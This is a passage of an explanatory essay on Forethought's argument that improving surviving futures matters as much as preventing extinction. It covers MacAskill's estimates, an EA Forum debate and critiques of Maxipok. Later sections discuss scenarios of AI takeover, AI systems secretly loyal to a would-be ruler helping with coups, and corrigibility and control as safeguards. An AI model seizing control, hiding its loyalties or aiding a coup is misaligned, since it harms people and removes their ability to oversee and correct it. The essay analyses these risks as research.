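The optimism about separate counting is hard to reconcile with *No Easy Eutopia*. In that paper, one star system's worth of bad things was enough to stop a civilisation of 10²² good star systems from being mostly great. Preventing threats wouldn't stop accidents, neglect or ordinary cruelty from causing that much harm, so a mostly great future would still be unlikely on such a view.

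Views with a ceiling and joint counting are much easier to satisfy, and Forethought suggests giving them at least a small fraction of all resources. If one of them is correct, this would secure most of the possible value while taking very little from everyone else.

### Rulers and majorities

Trade can't promote a view that nobody in power holds. Suppose 1% of people hold the correct view, and a random selection of people takes control of the future. The chance that at least one of them holds the correct view is 1% with a single ruler, about 10% with ten, 63% with a hundred, and almost 100% with a thousand.

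A reader of MacAskill and Moorhouse pointed out that a small group is also more likely to contain an unusually large proportion of people with the correct view. On average, these people hold 1% of power however many rulers there are. Concentrating power therefore doesn't change the expected value of the future if that value is proportional to their share. It does if they can trade, because the first 1% of power may then be worth far more than the next. In the most favourable case above, a world that gives them 1% of power gets almost all of the value, while a world with one random ruler has only a 1% chance of doing so. MacAskill confirmed that he had intended this argument.

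Rulers are not a random sample of people, and those who seek power may have worse values than average. But Moorhouse added that a world with more independent groups might also contain more groups that create something terrible, and bad things often matter more on views that limit how much value good things can add. Spreading power widely is therefore safest if something also prevents threats and cruelty.

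Democracy doesn't remove the problem, because a majority can ban what a minority values most. Forethought gives the example of MDMA and psychedelic drugs. Most rich countries ban them, although some people value them a great deal and they are arguably not very harmful to society, because most people don't value them highly. A future majority might ban the best kinds of experience because they seem strange. People may also vote to show loyalty to their group, without thinking much about what would be best. A system that lets minorities buy what they care about most would avoid some of these losses, but it would also let a rich minority buy things that the majority has good reason to forbid.

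Trade also fails if nobody gets to choose the future. Competition between groups might determine what happens regardless of what people want, or an idea might spread so effectively and discourage doubt so strongly that nobody can escape it. People could also make an irreversible decision before anyone knows what is worth trading for.

### MacAskill's estimates of F

MacAskill has changed his estimate of F more than once. In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, he put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it could be. He later raised this estimate to nearly 10% because of some of the arguments about agreement and trade. After studying them in more depth, he lowered it slightly, to between 5% and 10%.

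He describes the latest range as his best guess. It is well above the figures the Moral Power Laws hypothesis suggests, mainly because even a small group of reasonable actors might trade for a much larger share. It is far below 100% because many other groups may want as much as they can get. Someone who expected linear preferences to be rare and contracts reliable could reasonably choose a much higher number, and someone who expected a few people to seize power could choose a much lower one.

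The estimate also sets aside *s-risks*, the risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, which MacAskill calls "a big caveat". Suppose F would be 7.5% without them, but there is a one-in-twenty chance of a future as bad as the best one is good. F would then be

0.95 × 0.075 − 0.05 ≈ 0.02

or about 2%. With a one-in-ten chance, it would be negative.

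## Comparing the loss from extinction with the loss from a mediocre future

MacAskill and Trammell's technical supplement, *The basic case for better futures* (2025), splits expected value into survival, S, and flourishing, F. If F is only 5–10%, as MacAskill estimates, humanity could survive and still miss most of what it might have achieved. MacAskill and Trammell argue that improving the futures in which we survive is therefore about as important as making sure that we survive. They compare the two problems by their *scale* (how much value is at stake), *neglectedness* (how little others are doing about them) and *tractability* (how much progress extra effort would make).

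### Two gaps of different sizes

With an S of 80% and an F of 10%, the future is worth 0.8 × 0.1, or 8% of potential value. Removing all risk of a near-term catastrophe would raise S to 100% and add

1 × 0.1 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.02

or 2% of potential value. Making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one would raise F to 100% and add

0.8 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.72

or 72% of potential value, which is 36 times as much. Perfect survival adds so little because the futures it saves are worth only a tenth of V* on average. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do just as much good. (The two gains add up to 74%, although 92% of potential value is missing. People would get the other 18% only by solving both problems.)

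### What the same effort would buy

Nobody can solve either problem completely, so a donor needs to know what a little more effort would achieve. That depends on what we assume the same effort would do to S and to F.

| What the same effort does | Gain if spent on S | Gain if spent on F | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closes 1% of the gap to 100% | 0.0002 | 0.0072 | 36 |
| Adds one percentage point | 0.001 | 0.008 | 8 |
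| Raises the factor by 1% of its present level | 0.0008 | 0.0008 | 1 |

Forethought gives the ratios of 36 and 8. The ratio of 1 follows from the multiplication, since raising either factor by 1% raises the product by 1%. For small changes ΔS and ΔF, the general rule is

gain from work on F ÷ gain from work on S = (ΔF ÷ F) ÷ (ΔS ÷ S)

The better project is therefore the one that raises its own factor by the larger proportion, however far that factor is from 100%.

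If the best feasible future turned out to be twice as good as we thought, but the futures we expect stayed the same, F would fall to 5% and the ratios of 36 and 8 would rise to 76 and 16. A law that made surviving futures 1% better would still be worth as much as before.

Different kinds of evidence would support each of the three ratios.

A ratio of 36 is plausible if the missing value has many separate causes, and removing one cause recovers its share of the loss. Existential risk works roughly this way, since if pandemics make up a quarter of the risk, preventing them removes about a quarter of it. To show that F works the same way, researchers would have to list the main reasons why surviving futures fall short and show that fixing one helps even if the others remain. The earlier example of a future that scores 0.8 on each of ten factors suggests otherwise, because raising one factor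 to a perfect score closes only 3% of the gap. But that improvement also multiplies F by 1.25, which does as much good as raising S from 80% to 100%.

A ratio of 8 applies to efforts that shift probability from one outcome to another. Suppose surviving futures are either near-best or worthless, and one irreversible decision about who owns distant galaxies determines which kind we get. A campaign that makes the good decision one percentage point more likely adds one point to F. The ratio is 8 if an equally expensive campaign against war adds one point to S. Here the relevant evidence is how much similar campaigns have changed the odds of important decisions, and whether campaigners for safety succeed more often than campaigners for fairness or wisdom.

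A ratio of 1 fits progress that builds on what already exists. If F depends on the share of reasonable actors, and each of them persuades others at a steady rate, a programme that helps them might raise their share from 10% to 10.1%, but not to 11%. We could test this by checking whether movements gain supporters in proportion to their size.

Estimating the two changes directly would be better still. Suppose a billion dollars spent on pandemic defences raises S from 80% to 81%. Spending the same money on flourishing would do as much good if it raised F from 10% to 10.125%. Epidemiologists can at least study past outbreaks and test protective equipment. Nobody can observe F, so advocates of spending on flourishing would have to show that a law or institution changes what powerful people decide, that the change wouldn't have happened anyway, and that it lasts until people make irreversible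 decisions.

### How high could the ratio be?

Forethought also calculates the ratios for other values of S and F.

| S | F | Ratio for the same number of percentage points | Ratio for the same fraction of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 8 | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 19 | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 99 | 9,801 |

These ratios are correct, but the supplement mislabels the gains when S is 99% and F is 1%. It lists 0.0001 and 0.9801 as the gains from closing 1% of each gap, but they are the gains from closing each gap completely. Forethought leans towards the higher ratios and puts the scale of the flourishing problem at about 100 times that of the survival problem.

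One reason to lean that way is Trammell's earlier point that the worlds most in need of saving may have the worst futures. In the supplement's example, the world is equally likely to be well run, with an F of 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with an F of 1% and a 38% risk. The average future saved is then worth 1.9% of V*. Forethought compares this with an average F of 10%, which is about five times as large. But F is an average over the worlds that survive, and well-run worlds survive more often, so the correct average is 12%, which is more than six times as large.

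Another reason is that aliens might use the resources humanity leaves behind. Suppose that without us they would use half of those resources, and use them as well as we would on average, and that if we survive we split that half evenly with them. If our expected future is worth 10 and our best is worth 100, we have to subtract 2.5 from both, which is the value the aliens would have created with the resources we took. F then falls from 10% to 7.7%, and the ratio rises from 36 to 48. Forethought thinks it is about as likely as not that aliens would settle our part of the universe if no intelligent life from Earth did, but acknowledges that this is very hard to know.

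An argument in the other direction is that the worlds saved from AI takeover might be especially valuable. If computers can produce much more intelligence from the same hardware than we expect, a takeover is more likely, but a good future could also achieve more with its computers. Forethought finds this less convincing than the argument about badly run worlds, though it considers the question debatable.

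### Who else will do the work?

Most people don't want to die, so Forethought expects governments to spend more on preventing catastrophes as the dangers become obvious. US agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million when deciding how much to spend to reduce small risks of death. At that rate, avoiding a 0.1-percentage-point risk of a disaster that would kill every American would be worth over $1 trillion to Americans alone. Forethought doesn't expect anyone to spend that much, but takes the figure as a sign of how much people want to survive.

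Few people feel anything comparable about how their descendants will use other solar systems. Some dangers to flourishing, such as dictatorship, get a lot of attention, but important parts of the problem don't. For example, very few people work on preventing a military coup that uses AI. Forethought guesses that flourishing is 10 to 100 times as neglected as survival.

### MacAskill's answer on tractability

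In Forethought's introductory essay, MacAskill calls tractability the strongest argument against his view, and the reason he isn't confident that flourishing matters more than survival. The supplement explains why flourishing may be hard to improve:

- It may be easier to warn people about a danger to their lives than to interest them in something they don't care about. Some may actively resist, for example if giving rights to AI systems would cost them money.
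- One company or foundation can stockpile protective equipment or pay for safety research. Rules about space or digital minds usually require governments to agree.
- Some of the problems will arise only after AI has advanced much further, so early work may turn out to be irrelevant, and AI systems may be able to do it better later.
- A new field takes years to produce results, and by then superintelligent AI may already exist. Forethought thinks the work looks better if AI that matches humans across the board is at least three years away.

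MacAskill replies that tractability usually varies less than scale or neglectedness. If doubling the resources spent on a typical problem solves a tenth of it, a problem ten times harder would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, for the same progress. A single doubling would nearly solve a problem ten times easier. Forethought thinks problems this easy are rare among large and neglected ones, and that hopeless problems usually have some special feature, such as being impossible in theory or offering no way to start.

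His main reason for optimism is the history of work on AI takeover and engineered pandemics. A decade ago both problems seemed intractable, and he was very sceptical. Since then, researchers have worked out what might help, and founders have created dozens of organisations that donors can support. He expects early work on flourishing to follow the same path, starting with problems that already exist on a smaller scale. For instance, governments will soon have to decide who may mine asteroids, and AI companies already choose which values to train into their systems.

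This history is encouraging because it shows that a field can grow, but dozens of organisations can work on a risk without reducing it much. MacAskill also chose two fields that grew quickly, and there may be many others that people gave up on and forgot.

Forethought guesses that flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable than survival, which roughly cancels its greater neglectedness. If they cancel and scale favours flourishing by a factor of 100, an extra dollar should do about 100 times as much good when spent on flourishing as on survival. The combination of guesses least favourable to flourishing gives a factor of 10, and the most favourable gives 1,000. Forethought's conclusion that the two are "at least in the same ballpark" is far more cautious than its estimates imply. That caution seems right, given how rough the estimates are.

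The tractability estimate also depends on how we measure progress. Forethought prefers to measure it by the fraction of each gap closed. If the same effort would raise S and F by the same proportion, the fraction of the gap closed would be 36 times as large for S as for F. So a large part of the tractability penalty might simply reflect how far F is from 100%.

### The 2025 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum

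Members of the EA Forum debated the same choice on 17–23 March 2025, some months before MacAskill published the essays. In *Announcing*, Tremlett (2025) asked them how strongly they agreed or disagreed that "on the margin" it is better to reduce the chance of extinction than to increase the value of futures in which we survive. "On the margin" meant where the next talented person or funder without a preference would do the most good, so voters had to consider tractability as well as scale. *Best of*, the organisers' round-up, shows the final vote as an image and gives no totals in the text, but many voters explained their reasons.

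Much of the argument was about what counted as extinction. The statement referred to the extinction of all intelligent life that began on Earth, so an AI system that killed every human but then built a worthwhile civilisation would count as survival. In Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a written discussion held during the week, Moorhouse put the chance of such extinction this century at much less than 1%. MacAskill guessed 1–5% for an event that made it unavoidable. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a halt to AI development, thought an AI system would probably wipe out all life and that its successors wouldn't matter morally, so he put the risk at about 90% without a global moratorium.

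These definitions have a large effect on the comparison. Forethought's S counts most AI takeovers as failures to survive, whereas many participants counted them as bad futures in which intelligent life survives. Suppose we reclassify worthless AI takeovers as survival, which leaves a 3% risk of extinction, and keep expected value at 8% of potential value. S is then 97% and F about 8.2%, and the ratio rises from 36 to about 360, although only the labels have changed. Forethought admits that its dividing line is sometimes unintuitive, since some coups and takeovers count against S and others against F.

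Voters who favoured preventing extinction often accepted that more value was at stake in flourishing. In Tremlett's *Discussion Thread* (2025), a voter called Buck wrote that improving good futures was probably more important but much less tractable. Another, Mjreard, agreed that moving from 0% to 1% of possible value is worth as much as moving from 98% to 99%, but thought extinction was one of the very few events whose effects people could expect to last. Tremlett was uneasy about shaping the future in more detail than preventing extinction. He wrote that visions that would have seemed fine to him a century ago would probably seem bad today, while most moral views support preventing extinction.

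A voter on the other side, Derek Shiller, pointed out that everyone has a reason to fear extinction, but few people are thinking about how to reach a worthwhile future. Someone replied that almost every political movement wants to make the future better. Shiller answered that most of these movements assume the world will keep working roughly as it has for the past 50 years. Few people, he said, are planning for a time when very capable AI is common. That answer makes his claim that this work is neglected more believable, but much narrower.

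Participants also doubted that the value of a statistical life is good evidence of how much people want to survive. Governments use it to compare small safety measures, and their spending is inconsistent. One commenter observed that they spend far more per life saved on air safety than on preventing disease. If people are less willing to pay for survival than Forethought assumes, survival will also remain more neglected than it assumes.

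The philosopher Andreas Mogensen asked MacAskill whether his case depends on people soon making irreversible decisions. Extinction is permanent, but later generations can undo changes in values and institutions. MacAskill replied that permanent lock-in this century is quite a bit more likely than extinction. AI might enforce institutions indefinitely or keep rulers alive, and whoever settles a star system first might be able to defend it against anyone. Smaller changes could matter by influencing what gets locked in. Mogensen's instinct was that extinction is at least as likely as lock-in, though he hadn't thought about it much. If later generations can reverse nearly everything, work on flourishing will have little lasting effect, however low F is.

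Michael St Jules, an independent researcher, reached MacAskill's conclusion from a different moral view. He doesn't think it is good to create happy people for their own sake, but wants anyone who does exist to have a good life. On that view, preventing extinction benefits only the billions of people who would otherwise die, whereas improving the future could help far more people who will exist. MacAskill objected that almost anything we do changes which people are born, so we can't make things better for particular future people. St Jules replied that on some versions of his view it is still better for a person with a good life to exist than for someone else to exist with a worse one.

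### Projects that affect both

Several people rejected the choice between preventing extinction and improving the quality of the future. The Forum user jackva argued in *jackva's quick takes* that few projects predictably help with one goal and not the other. He also thought that publicly weighing extinction against other losses could alienate possible allies. In a comment on Tremlett's announcement, Dan Keys compared the situation to a serious car crash, which is worth avoiding both because it might kill you and because it might ruin your life if you survive. A post collected in EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* argued that activities that serve both goals seem to offer more leverage for improving the future than activities that mainly improve its quality.

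The comparison is still useful when a project raises both S and F. Suppose a treaty raised S from 80% to 82% and F from 10% to 10.5%. Expected value would rise from 0.08 to 0.0861, and about two-thirds of the gain would come from the small change in F. Judging the treaty only by the lives it might save would greatly underestimate its value.

Some projects might also raise one factor and lower the other. In April 2026, a participant in the Forum's *Better Futures Discussion Thread* asked whether some methods of controlling AI could be bad for future digital minds. If such a method raised S from 80% to 84% but lowered F from 10% to 9%, expected value would fall from 0.08 to 0.0756. The same participant asked whether donors should radically cut spending on nuclear and biological risks. We can't answer that from the factor of 36 alone, because work on those risks might still improve S by a larger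 proportion than any available work would improve F.

### Objections from April 2026

Another commenter was surprised that someone with such a low estimate of F would prefer to pause AI development later rather than immediately. An immediate pause would give people time to improve AI systems' moral reasoning and spread the idea of better futures before the best opportunities passed. One reply was that a pause might be ten times as useful once AI could help solve these problems, so an international pause in two years would be better than one now. The writer was tentative about this and supported efforts to make a pause possible. The disagreement depends partly on whether AI systems in two years would give honest moral advice or tell people what they wanted to hear.

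*No Easy Eutopia* compares reaching a near-best future to sailing to a small island. One commenter agreed that the island is small, but thought people should improve the ship instead of aiming for a place they will probably never reach. In the commenter's view, improving the ship meant developing better institutions and moral judgement, which would lead to a better future even if society never reached a near-best one.

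This is a good argument about which projects to choose, but it doesn't weaken the case for raising F. F is an average, so an improvement counts even if the future never comes close to the best. On Forethought's figures, raising F from 10% to 12.5% is worth as much as eliminating existential risk this century. MacAskill's own aim is also closer to improving the ship than the objection suggests. He wants to reach *viatopia*, his term for a state in which society can guide itself towards the best outcomes without anyone having to know in advance what they are. The two approaches would conflict if reaching a safe and pleasant state made further improvement harder.

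Another participant doubted that anyone's actions could have effects for millions of years. Moorhouse said he wasn't confident that they could, but thought it plausible enough to influence priorities. He added that longtermism rarely changes his view of what Forethought should work on, because most of Forethought's topics could matter enormously within our lifetimes. A project with large benefits this century can be justified without a high ratio of F to S.

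Moorhouse warned that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of V* could still be splendid, which he called a "missing mood" in the series. His warning also raises a problem for Forethought's definition of survival, which counts any future within 0.1 percentage points of zero as a failure to survive. A hundred-thousandth is 0.001%, so if people settled permanently for such a future this century, the calculation would treat it the same as the death of everyone on Earth.

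## Should reducing existential risk be the only priority?

Treating a splendid but limited future as equivalent to everyone's death would do little harm if hardly any futures were splendid but limited. Bostrom's rule Maxipok, which tells people to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, relies on a similar assumption. It would be the right rule if every likely future were either close to the best one or close to worthless. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, argues that likely futures don't all fall into these two groups.

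### A government that makes the world safer and worse

Suppose small terrorist groups become able to build weapons that would kill everyone. The world's governments could form a strong world government, which would cut this century's risk of extinction from 1% to zero. It would also make authoritarian control permanent and reduce cultural and moral diversity, making the future worth 5% less at every later time. If a future in which humanity survives would otherwise be worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the world government and 95 with it. Maxipok still recommends forming it, because under that rule only the extra percentage point of safety matters.

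Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K the expected value of the future if people avoid it. The letter *x* marks an action, and *b* marks a baseline in which someone wastes the same time or money. Then

Gain = (Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

The first part is the action's *existential impact* and the second is its *trajectory impact*. For the world government, the existential impact is 0.01 × 100 = 1 and the trajectory impact is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5, for a total of −4. P corresponds roughly to S, and K to F × V*.

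To test Maxipok, Forethought restates it as the claim that, in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action that is nearly the best overall must also be nearly the best at reducing existential risk. This follows fairly directly from a premise called *Dichotomy*, which holds that possible futures form two clusters, one of very low value and one of very high value, whatever anyone does. If people can change the probability of ending up in the low cluster, and differences within each cluster are small, nothing else they could do for the future matters much.

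### Three reasons to expect all or nothing

Bostrom himself suggested one reason, that many sufficiently good civilisations might gradually approach the best possible path. Similarly, a planet's gravity pulls in objects that come close enough, while others fly past. If so, a civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of potential value would go on to achieve 90%.

MacAskill and Assadi reply with the case of an immortal dictator of the whole world. No rival or evolutionary pressure limits what he can do, so the future depends on what he wants. Like the people in Forethought's dilemma about moral truth, he might learn what is good and not care, or prefer not to find out. Great wealth wouldn't necessarily make people turn to morality either. Someone who wants to be the richest person alive stops wanting more money once he is far enough ahead, but if many people want to be the richest, none of them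 can stop. These examples don't show that convergence is unlikely, but Dichotomy requires near-certainty, so a moderate chance of a mediocre, permanent regime is enough to undermine it.

Another possible reason is that value has a ceiling which almost any decent civilisation would approach. The ceiling would have to be low enough for most surviving futures to come close to it, but high enough that the present world isn't already close. Otherwise a long future would add little. Forethought also doubts that there is a matching limit on how bad things can be.

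Its example is a future in which the solar system's resources support a huge number of beings in excruciating pain. A new technology would either make that future ten times as large or, with probability *p*, bring civilisation to a painless end before the suffering began. If ten times as much suffering is ten times as bad, the technology is worth using only when *p* is above 0.9. (The paper says *p* must be below 0.1, which doesn't fit its description of the choice.) MacAskill and Assadi find it plausible that suffering adds up this way, and they conclude that badness has no limit.

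Without that limit, futures in which humanity survives could range from excellent to appalling, rather than forming a single cluster. Survival might even be bad in expectation, because a tiny chance of the worst future could outweigh everything good, as in *No Easy Eutopia*. Removing the limit is therefore a poor way to defend Maxipok, since it might imply that extinction is better than survival.

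The remaining defence is that the best uses of resources are vastly better than the rest, an idea similar to the Moral Power Laws hypothesis. MacAskill and Assadi call the best use *valorium*, whatever it turns out to be. On this view, a future in which people make valorium is enormously good, and any other future is worth almost nothing by comparison. More precisely, the claim is that the other non-harmful uses people are likely to choose are worth, on average, less than a thousandth as much as the near-best ones.

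The evidence about human experience is mixed. Fyodor Dostoevsky, who had epilepsy, wrote that one could give up ten years of life for a few seconds of the bliss it brought him. But people's sense of brightness, loudness and weight grows roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and there are some signs that pleasure does too. If so, each doubling of the stimulus would add only a fixed amount of pleasure. Still, some kinds of experience could be far better than others. Holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, while both are many times better than eating ice cream.

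Forethought also offers readers a choice between a gamble and ten years that are always as good as the best experiences of their lives. The gamble gives a 99.9% chance of ten neutral years and a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best experience possible. Someone who thinks the best possible experience is over a thousand times better than any they have had should prefer the gamble, but few people would choose it.

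Our imagination may be a poor guide, though. In a few minutes, an animal can lose all chance of having offspring, but nothing can help it as much in that time. This may be why evolution made terrible pain much easier to produce than rapture. Minds with a different history might have joys as intense as our worst pains. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about whether the best uses of resources are that much better.

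### Divided space and divided opinions

Even if valorium is a thousand times better than anything else, the value of the future can fall anywhere between the two extremes, because different groups may hold different parts of space. A group that settles a star system might be able to defend it against a much stronger attacker. The attacker would have to hit targets from light years away, while the defender could hide behind dust clouds or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted. The first division of space could then last indefinitely, and the value of the future would depend on how much space went to groups that use it well.

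If those groups hold 3% of resources and everyone else gets a thousandth as much value from each unit, F is about 3.1%. If they hold 40%, F is about 40.1%. Raising their share from 3% to 4% would make the future about a third more valuable without averting anything we would normally call a catastrophe.

The argument is less clear if space is divided among a very large number of groups. Suppose there are ten thousand equal regions, and each independently has a 10% chance of being used well. The successes and failures average out, so almost every surviving future achieves between 9% and 11% of potential value. Dichotomy requires a tight cluster like this, but it also requires that nobody can move the cluster, and a period of open moral debate before settlement might raise each region's chance to 11%. With so many groups, though, a campaign has to reach most of them to make much difference.

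MacAskill and Assadi's other general argument is that we should be very uncertain about how the value of possible futures is distributed. If someone thinks that futures are equally likely to form two clusters or to be spread evenly, they give half of their probability to the even spread, and much of that half falls on futures of middling value.

A defender of Dichotomy could reply that the worlds where it is true matter more because their best futures are so much better. Some ways of comparing moral theories support this if the best uses of resources are extremely good. But the same reasoning gives even more weight to more extreme theories, such as views on which the best use is 1,000 times, 100,000 times or ten billion times as good as ordinary uses. Unless each view is at least a hundred times less likely than the one before, it adds more to the expected value, and if the series continues,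 the total has no limit. Forethought takes this as a reason to distrust such comparisons. *No Easy Eutopia* relied on similar comparisons when it advised people who are unsure to lean towards demanding moral views, so distrusting them also weakens part of the earlier case for a low F.

### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

Bostrom offered Maxipok as a rule of thumb, so one counterexample doesn't refute it. The world government example shows that Maxipok sometimes gives the wrong answer, but to replace it, critics need a rule that gives better answers and that people can follow. Maxipok has an advantage because rival countries that disagree about almost everything can still agree not to destroy the world. If they agreed to "improve the future" instead, each would propose its own version.

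A defender could also accept a weaker premise than Dichotomy, that most permanent arrangements that spoil the future spoil it badly. If a dictatorship or an unfair division of space would leave less than a tenth of the value that people could otherwise expect, it counts as an existential catastrophe, and Maxipok already requires preventing it. This defence is reasonable, but it brings Maxipok much closer to its critics' position. Anyone who followed the rule would have to work on constitutions and property in space as well as on pandemics. The remaining disagreement would mainly concern smaller losses, such as the 5% in the world government example.

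Maxipok might also be right if only existential catastrophes have lasting effects, and the effects of wars, dictatorships and changes in values all fade eventually. MacAskill and Assadi point out that this would support a narrower rule of protecting the survival of the civilisation that humans began. That rule would give no priority to aligning AI, because AI systems that killed everyone could continue that civilisation without us. They also reject the claim that everything else fades, for the reasons MacAskill gave Mogensen in the Forum debate. A dictator who expected to hold power for only ten years might use the time to secure another twenty, and by then have AI that could enforce his rule forever.

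In *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, MacAskill and Assadi propose that longtermists work on *grand challenges*, which are events where people's decisions could change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1%. If S is 80%, a 0.1% change is equivalent to changing the chance of survival by 0.08 percentage points. Grand challenges include existential risks, which they still consider extremely important. One reader objected that Maxipok assumes we know how to reduce existential risk, when people can't agree whether to stop AI development or to continue and hope to make AI safe before less careful developers build it. Grand challenges have the same problem, perhaps more severely, since people disagree even more about what would make the future better.

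### Does the argument tell people to seek power?

If F rises with the share that reasonable actors hold, people who think themselves reasonable may conclude that they should get as much power as they can. Forethought considers this idea at the end of *Convergence and Compromise* and mostly rejects it.

The answer depends on who would agree with you after careful reflection. Suppose first that almost nobody would, that you have a billionth of all power, and that the future is on course for a hundred-millionth of the value it would have if you had all the power. A very successful career increases your power a hundredfold and raises the value of the future to a millionth of that maximum, which is a gain of about one millionth.

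Now suppose that a good proportion of humans, aliens and AI systems would agree with you, and that S is 80% and F is 10%. Raising S from 80% to 80.001% gains just as much:

0.00001 × 0.1 = 0.000001

Forethought thinks someone who devotes their life to the problem can do better than this. If so, people should act mainly as if they were in the second situation, where helping everyone survive and reflect is worth more than getting a larger share for themselves.

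The estimate is optimistic for most people. If 20,000 people each raised S by that amount, they would remove all of the remaining risk, so the average member of a large movement can't have that much effect. The estimate is more believable for one of a few hundred people working on a neglected danger.

A more serious problem is that the calculation gives the least reason for restraint to the people who need it most. Someone who had a thousandth of all power and could increase it a hundredfold would gain almost a tenth of the maximum in the first situation, even without trade. That is about a hundred thousand times the ordinary person's gain. The leader of a powerful country or AI company might find this tempting.

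Other reasons for restraint apply to powerful people too. *Considerations for growing the pie*, a 2026 post that draws mostly on MacAskill's work, compares increasing your own side's share of the pie with making the whole pie larger. One reason it gives for restraint is that other people face the same choice and can reason the same way.

In an invented example, ten groups have 10 units of resources each. Each group can either add 5 units, which all ten share equally, or take a total of 1 unit from the other nine. Taking always looks better to a single group, since it gains 1 unit instead of 0.5. But each group ends up with 15 units if all ten add, and only 10 if all ten take. A group should therefore add if choosing to add is good evidence that the others will too. Here, the evidence is good enough if it raises the probability that each other group adds by about 9 percentage points.

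Most people would cooperate with an exact copy of themselves made a few seconds ago, and it isn't obvious how different the copy would have to become before they should stop. The post's writer thinks this reason to cooperate might be very strong but isn't sure. It applies least to ruthless rivals, who don't reason this way and won't become more cooperative because someone else is.

The writer gives two further reasons that don't depend on what rivals do. First, you might be wrong, so you should think of your friends as well-informed people who may come to disagree with you, not as champions of the truth. Second, if other people's values still differ from yours after reflection, their preferences may deserve some weight. A further, practical reason is that people are more willing to help with a project they approve of than with one that takes something from them.

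This doesn't mean people should let others exploit them. The writer accepts that it may be right to claim some share and to respond in kind to people who don't cooperate. A commenter objected that the most successful people talk about growing the pie, let everyone else do the work and then take the pie for themselves. They suggested copying arrangements that make this harder, such as cooperatives, or free software licences that stop a project's leader from shutting out the people who built it.

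In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill points out that the movements for abolition, women's suffrage and civil rights all spent decades building influence, so he doesn't oppose all attempts to gain power. He prefers methods that tend to succeed when the person using them is right, such as public argument, and wants people to empower others and build systems that spread power widely. He describes his practical proposals as mostly untested and expects many to be misguided or even harmful.

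### AI takeover and a small human share

Preventing AI takeover mainly raises S on Forethought's definition. Owen Cotton-Barratt classified the risk differently in Tremlett's discussion thread, writing that nearly all existential risk from AI concerns the value of futures in which "we" survive, even if every human dies. He thought the risk of all intelligence from Earth going extinct came mostly from future war.

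Humans might also survive a takeover. According to *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, AI systems may well keep almost all of space for themselves and leave humanity a small but comfortable part. Species usually die out today because protecting them takes a lot of resources, and farm animals suffer because people use them. A sufficiently advanced AI could look after humanity with very little of its resources and would have no use for human labour. It would need to care about people only slightly, perhaps as much as we would care about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses, and it might learn that much concern from human writing.

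Commenters thought this too hopeful. One argued that for an AI that surrounded the Sun with machines to collect its energy, leaving enough light for the Earth would be like a billionaire giving away a couple of dollars. The amount is trivial, but billionaires still don't give money to everyone who asks. Others replied that people do spend something on endangered species, and that a similar fraction of an AI's resources would be enough for humanity. An AI in a hurry might also use up the Earth's living things first and recreate humanity later from genetic data and archives, which would preserve humanity's future but kill everyone now alive.

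The post compares this outcome with waiting. If humanity delayed advanced AI for 1,000 years and then kept control of it, at Christiano's rate it would lose only about a ten-millionth of the value within reach. It might lose nearly all of that value in an early takeover. This is Bostrom's argument for safety over speed, applied to humanity's share instead of its survival. As in Bostrom's version, the delay would harm people alive today, since advanced AI might have greatly extended their lives.

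How bad a small share would be depends on what is valuable. If the value of humanity's future has a low ceiling, one flourishing star system might be nearly as good as possible. On a linear view, where value grows in proportion to resources, that system is only one of the roughly 10²² that humanity could have had, and almost all the value depends on what the AI does with the rest. The AI could make paperclips, torture simulated enemies or build a flourishing civilisation of its own.

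MacAskill therefore puts more weight than usual on *value-alignment*, which means giving AI good aims. Two other approaches, *corrigibility* (the AI accepts correction) and *control* (people can stop the AI from doing harm even if it tries), mainly raise S. Value-alignment can also raise F, by improving what AI does after a takeover and by giving human leaders better advice if they stay in charge. The approaches can conflict, because an AI that revises its own moral views may be harder to predict and correct.

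### Power on Earth and property in space

Preventing dictatorship mainly raises F, although it also raises S if the dictatorship would be permanent and leave a future of almost no value. MacAskill cites research by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on how AI could make coups easier. AI systems that replace soldiers and officials might be openly loyal to one leader or secretly loyal to someone else. A small group might also have sole access to the most powerful AI systems. Governments could buy military AI from several suppliers, limit what even a company's senior executives can do with its systems, and require AI to obey the law and refuse to help with coups.

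Some of these measures could conflict with safety. A country with a large lead in AI could slow down at the most dangerous moments without being overtaken, but it might also end up ruling everyone else. MacAskill suggests that the leader could promise to share power and benefits, since 80% of a very large total is better than an 80% chance of all of it. That is true for someone who mostly wants security and comfort. But for someone who values gains in proportion to their size, the two are worth the same, so the promise would appeal least to people with unlimited ambitions.

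Rules for space mainly raise F, since nearly all the resources anyone will ever use are outside the solar system. They might also raise S a little by giving rivals less to fight over. MacAskill expects that, as things stand, whoever reaches these resources first will probably keep them. The Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country or company that captured much of it could outgrow all the others without a war.

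Small legal changes might help. A new treaty could require international agreement before anyone claims resources beyond the solar system, or could limit what people may take once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. Such rules could also expire unless countries renew them. Governments created Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, under interim agreements and started negotiating permanent ones five years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

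One commenter on Forethought's newsletter wrote that the case for leaving work on flourishing until later is generally overstated, and that waiting makes sense only if others will do the work when it becomes urgent. MacAskill's view of space supports this, since he thinks there may be only a few years between when leaders realise that large-scale settlement is coming and when it begins.

### Better decisions and better decision-makers

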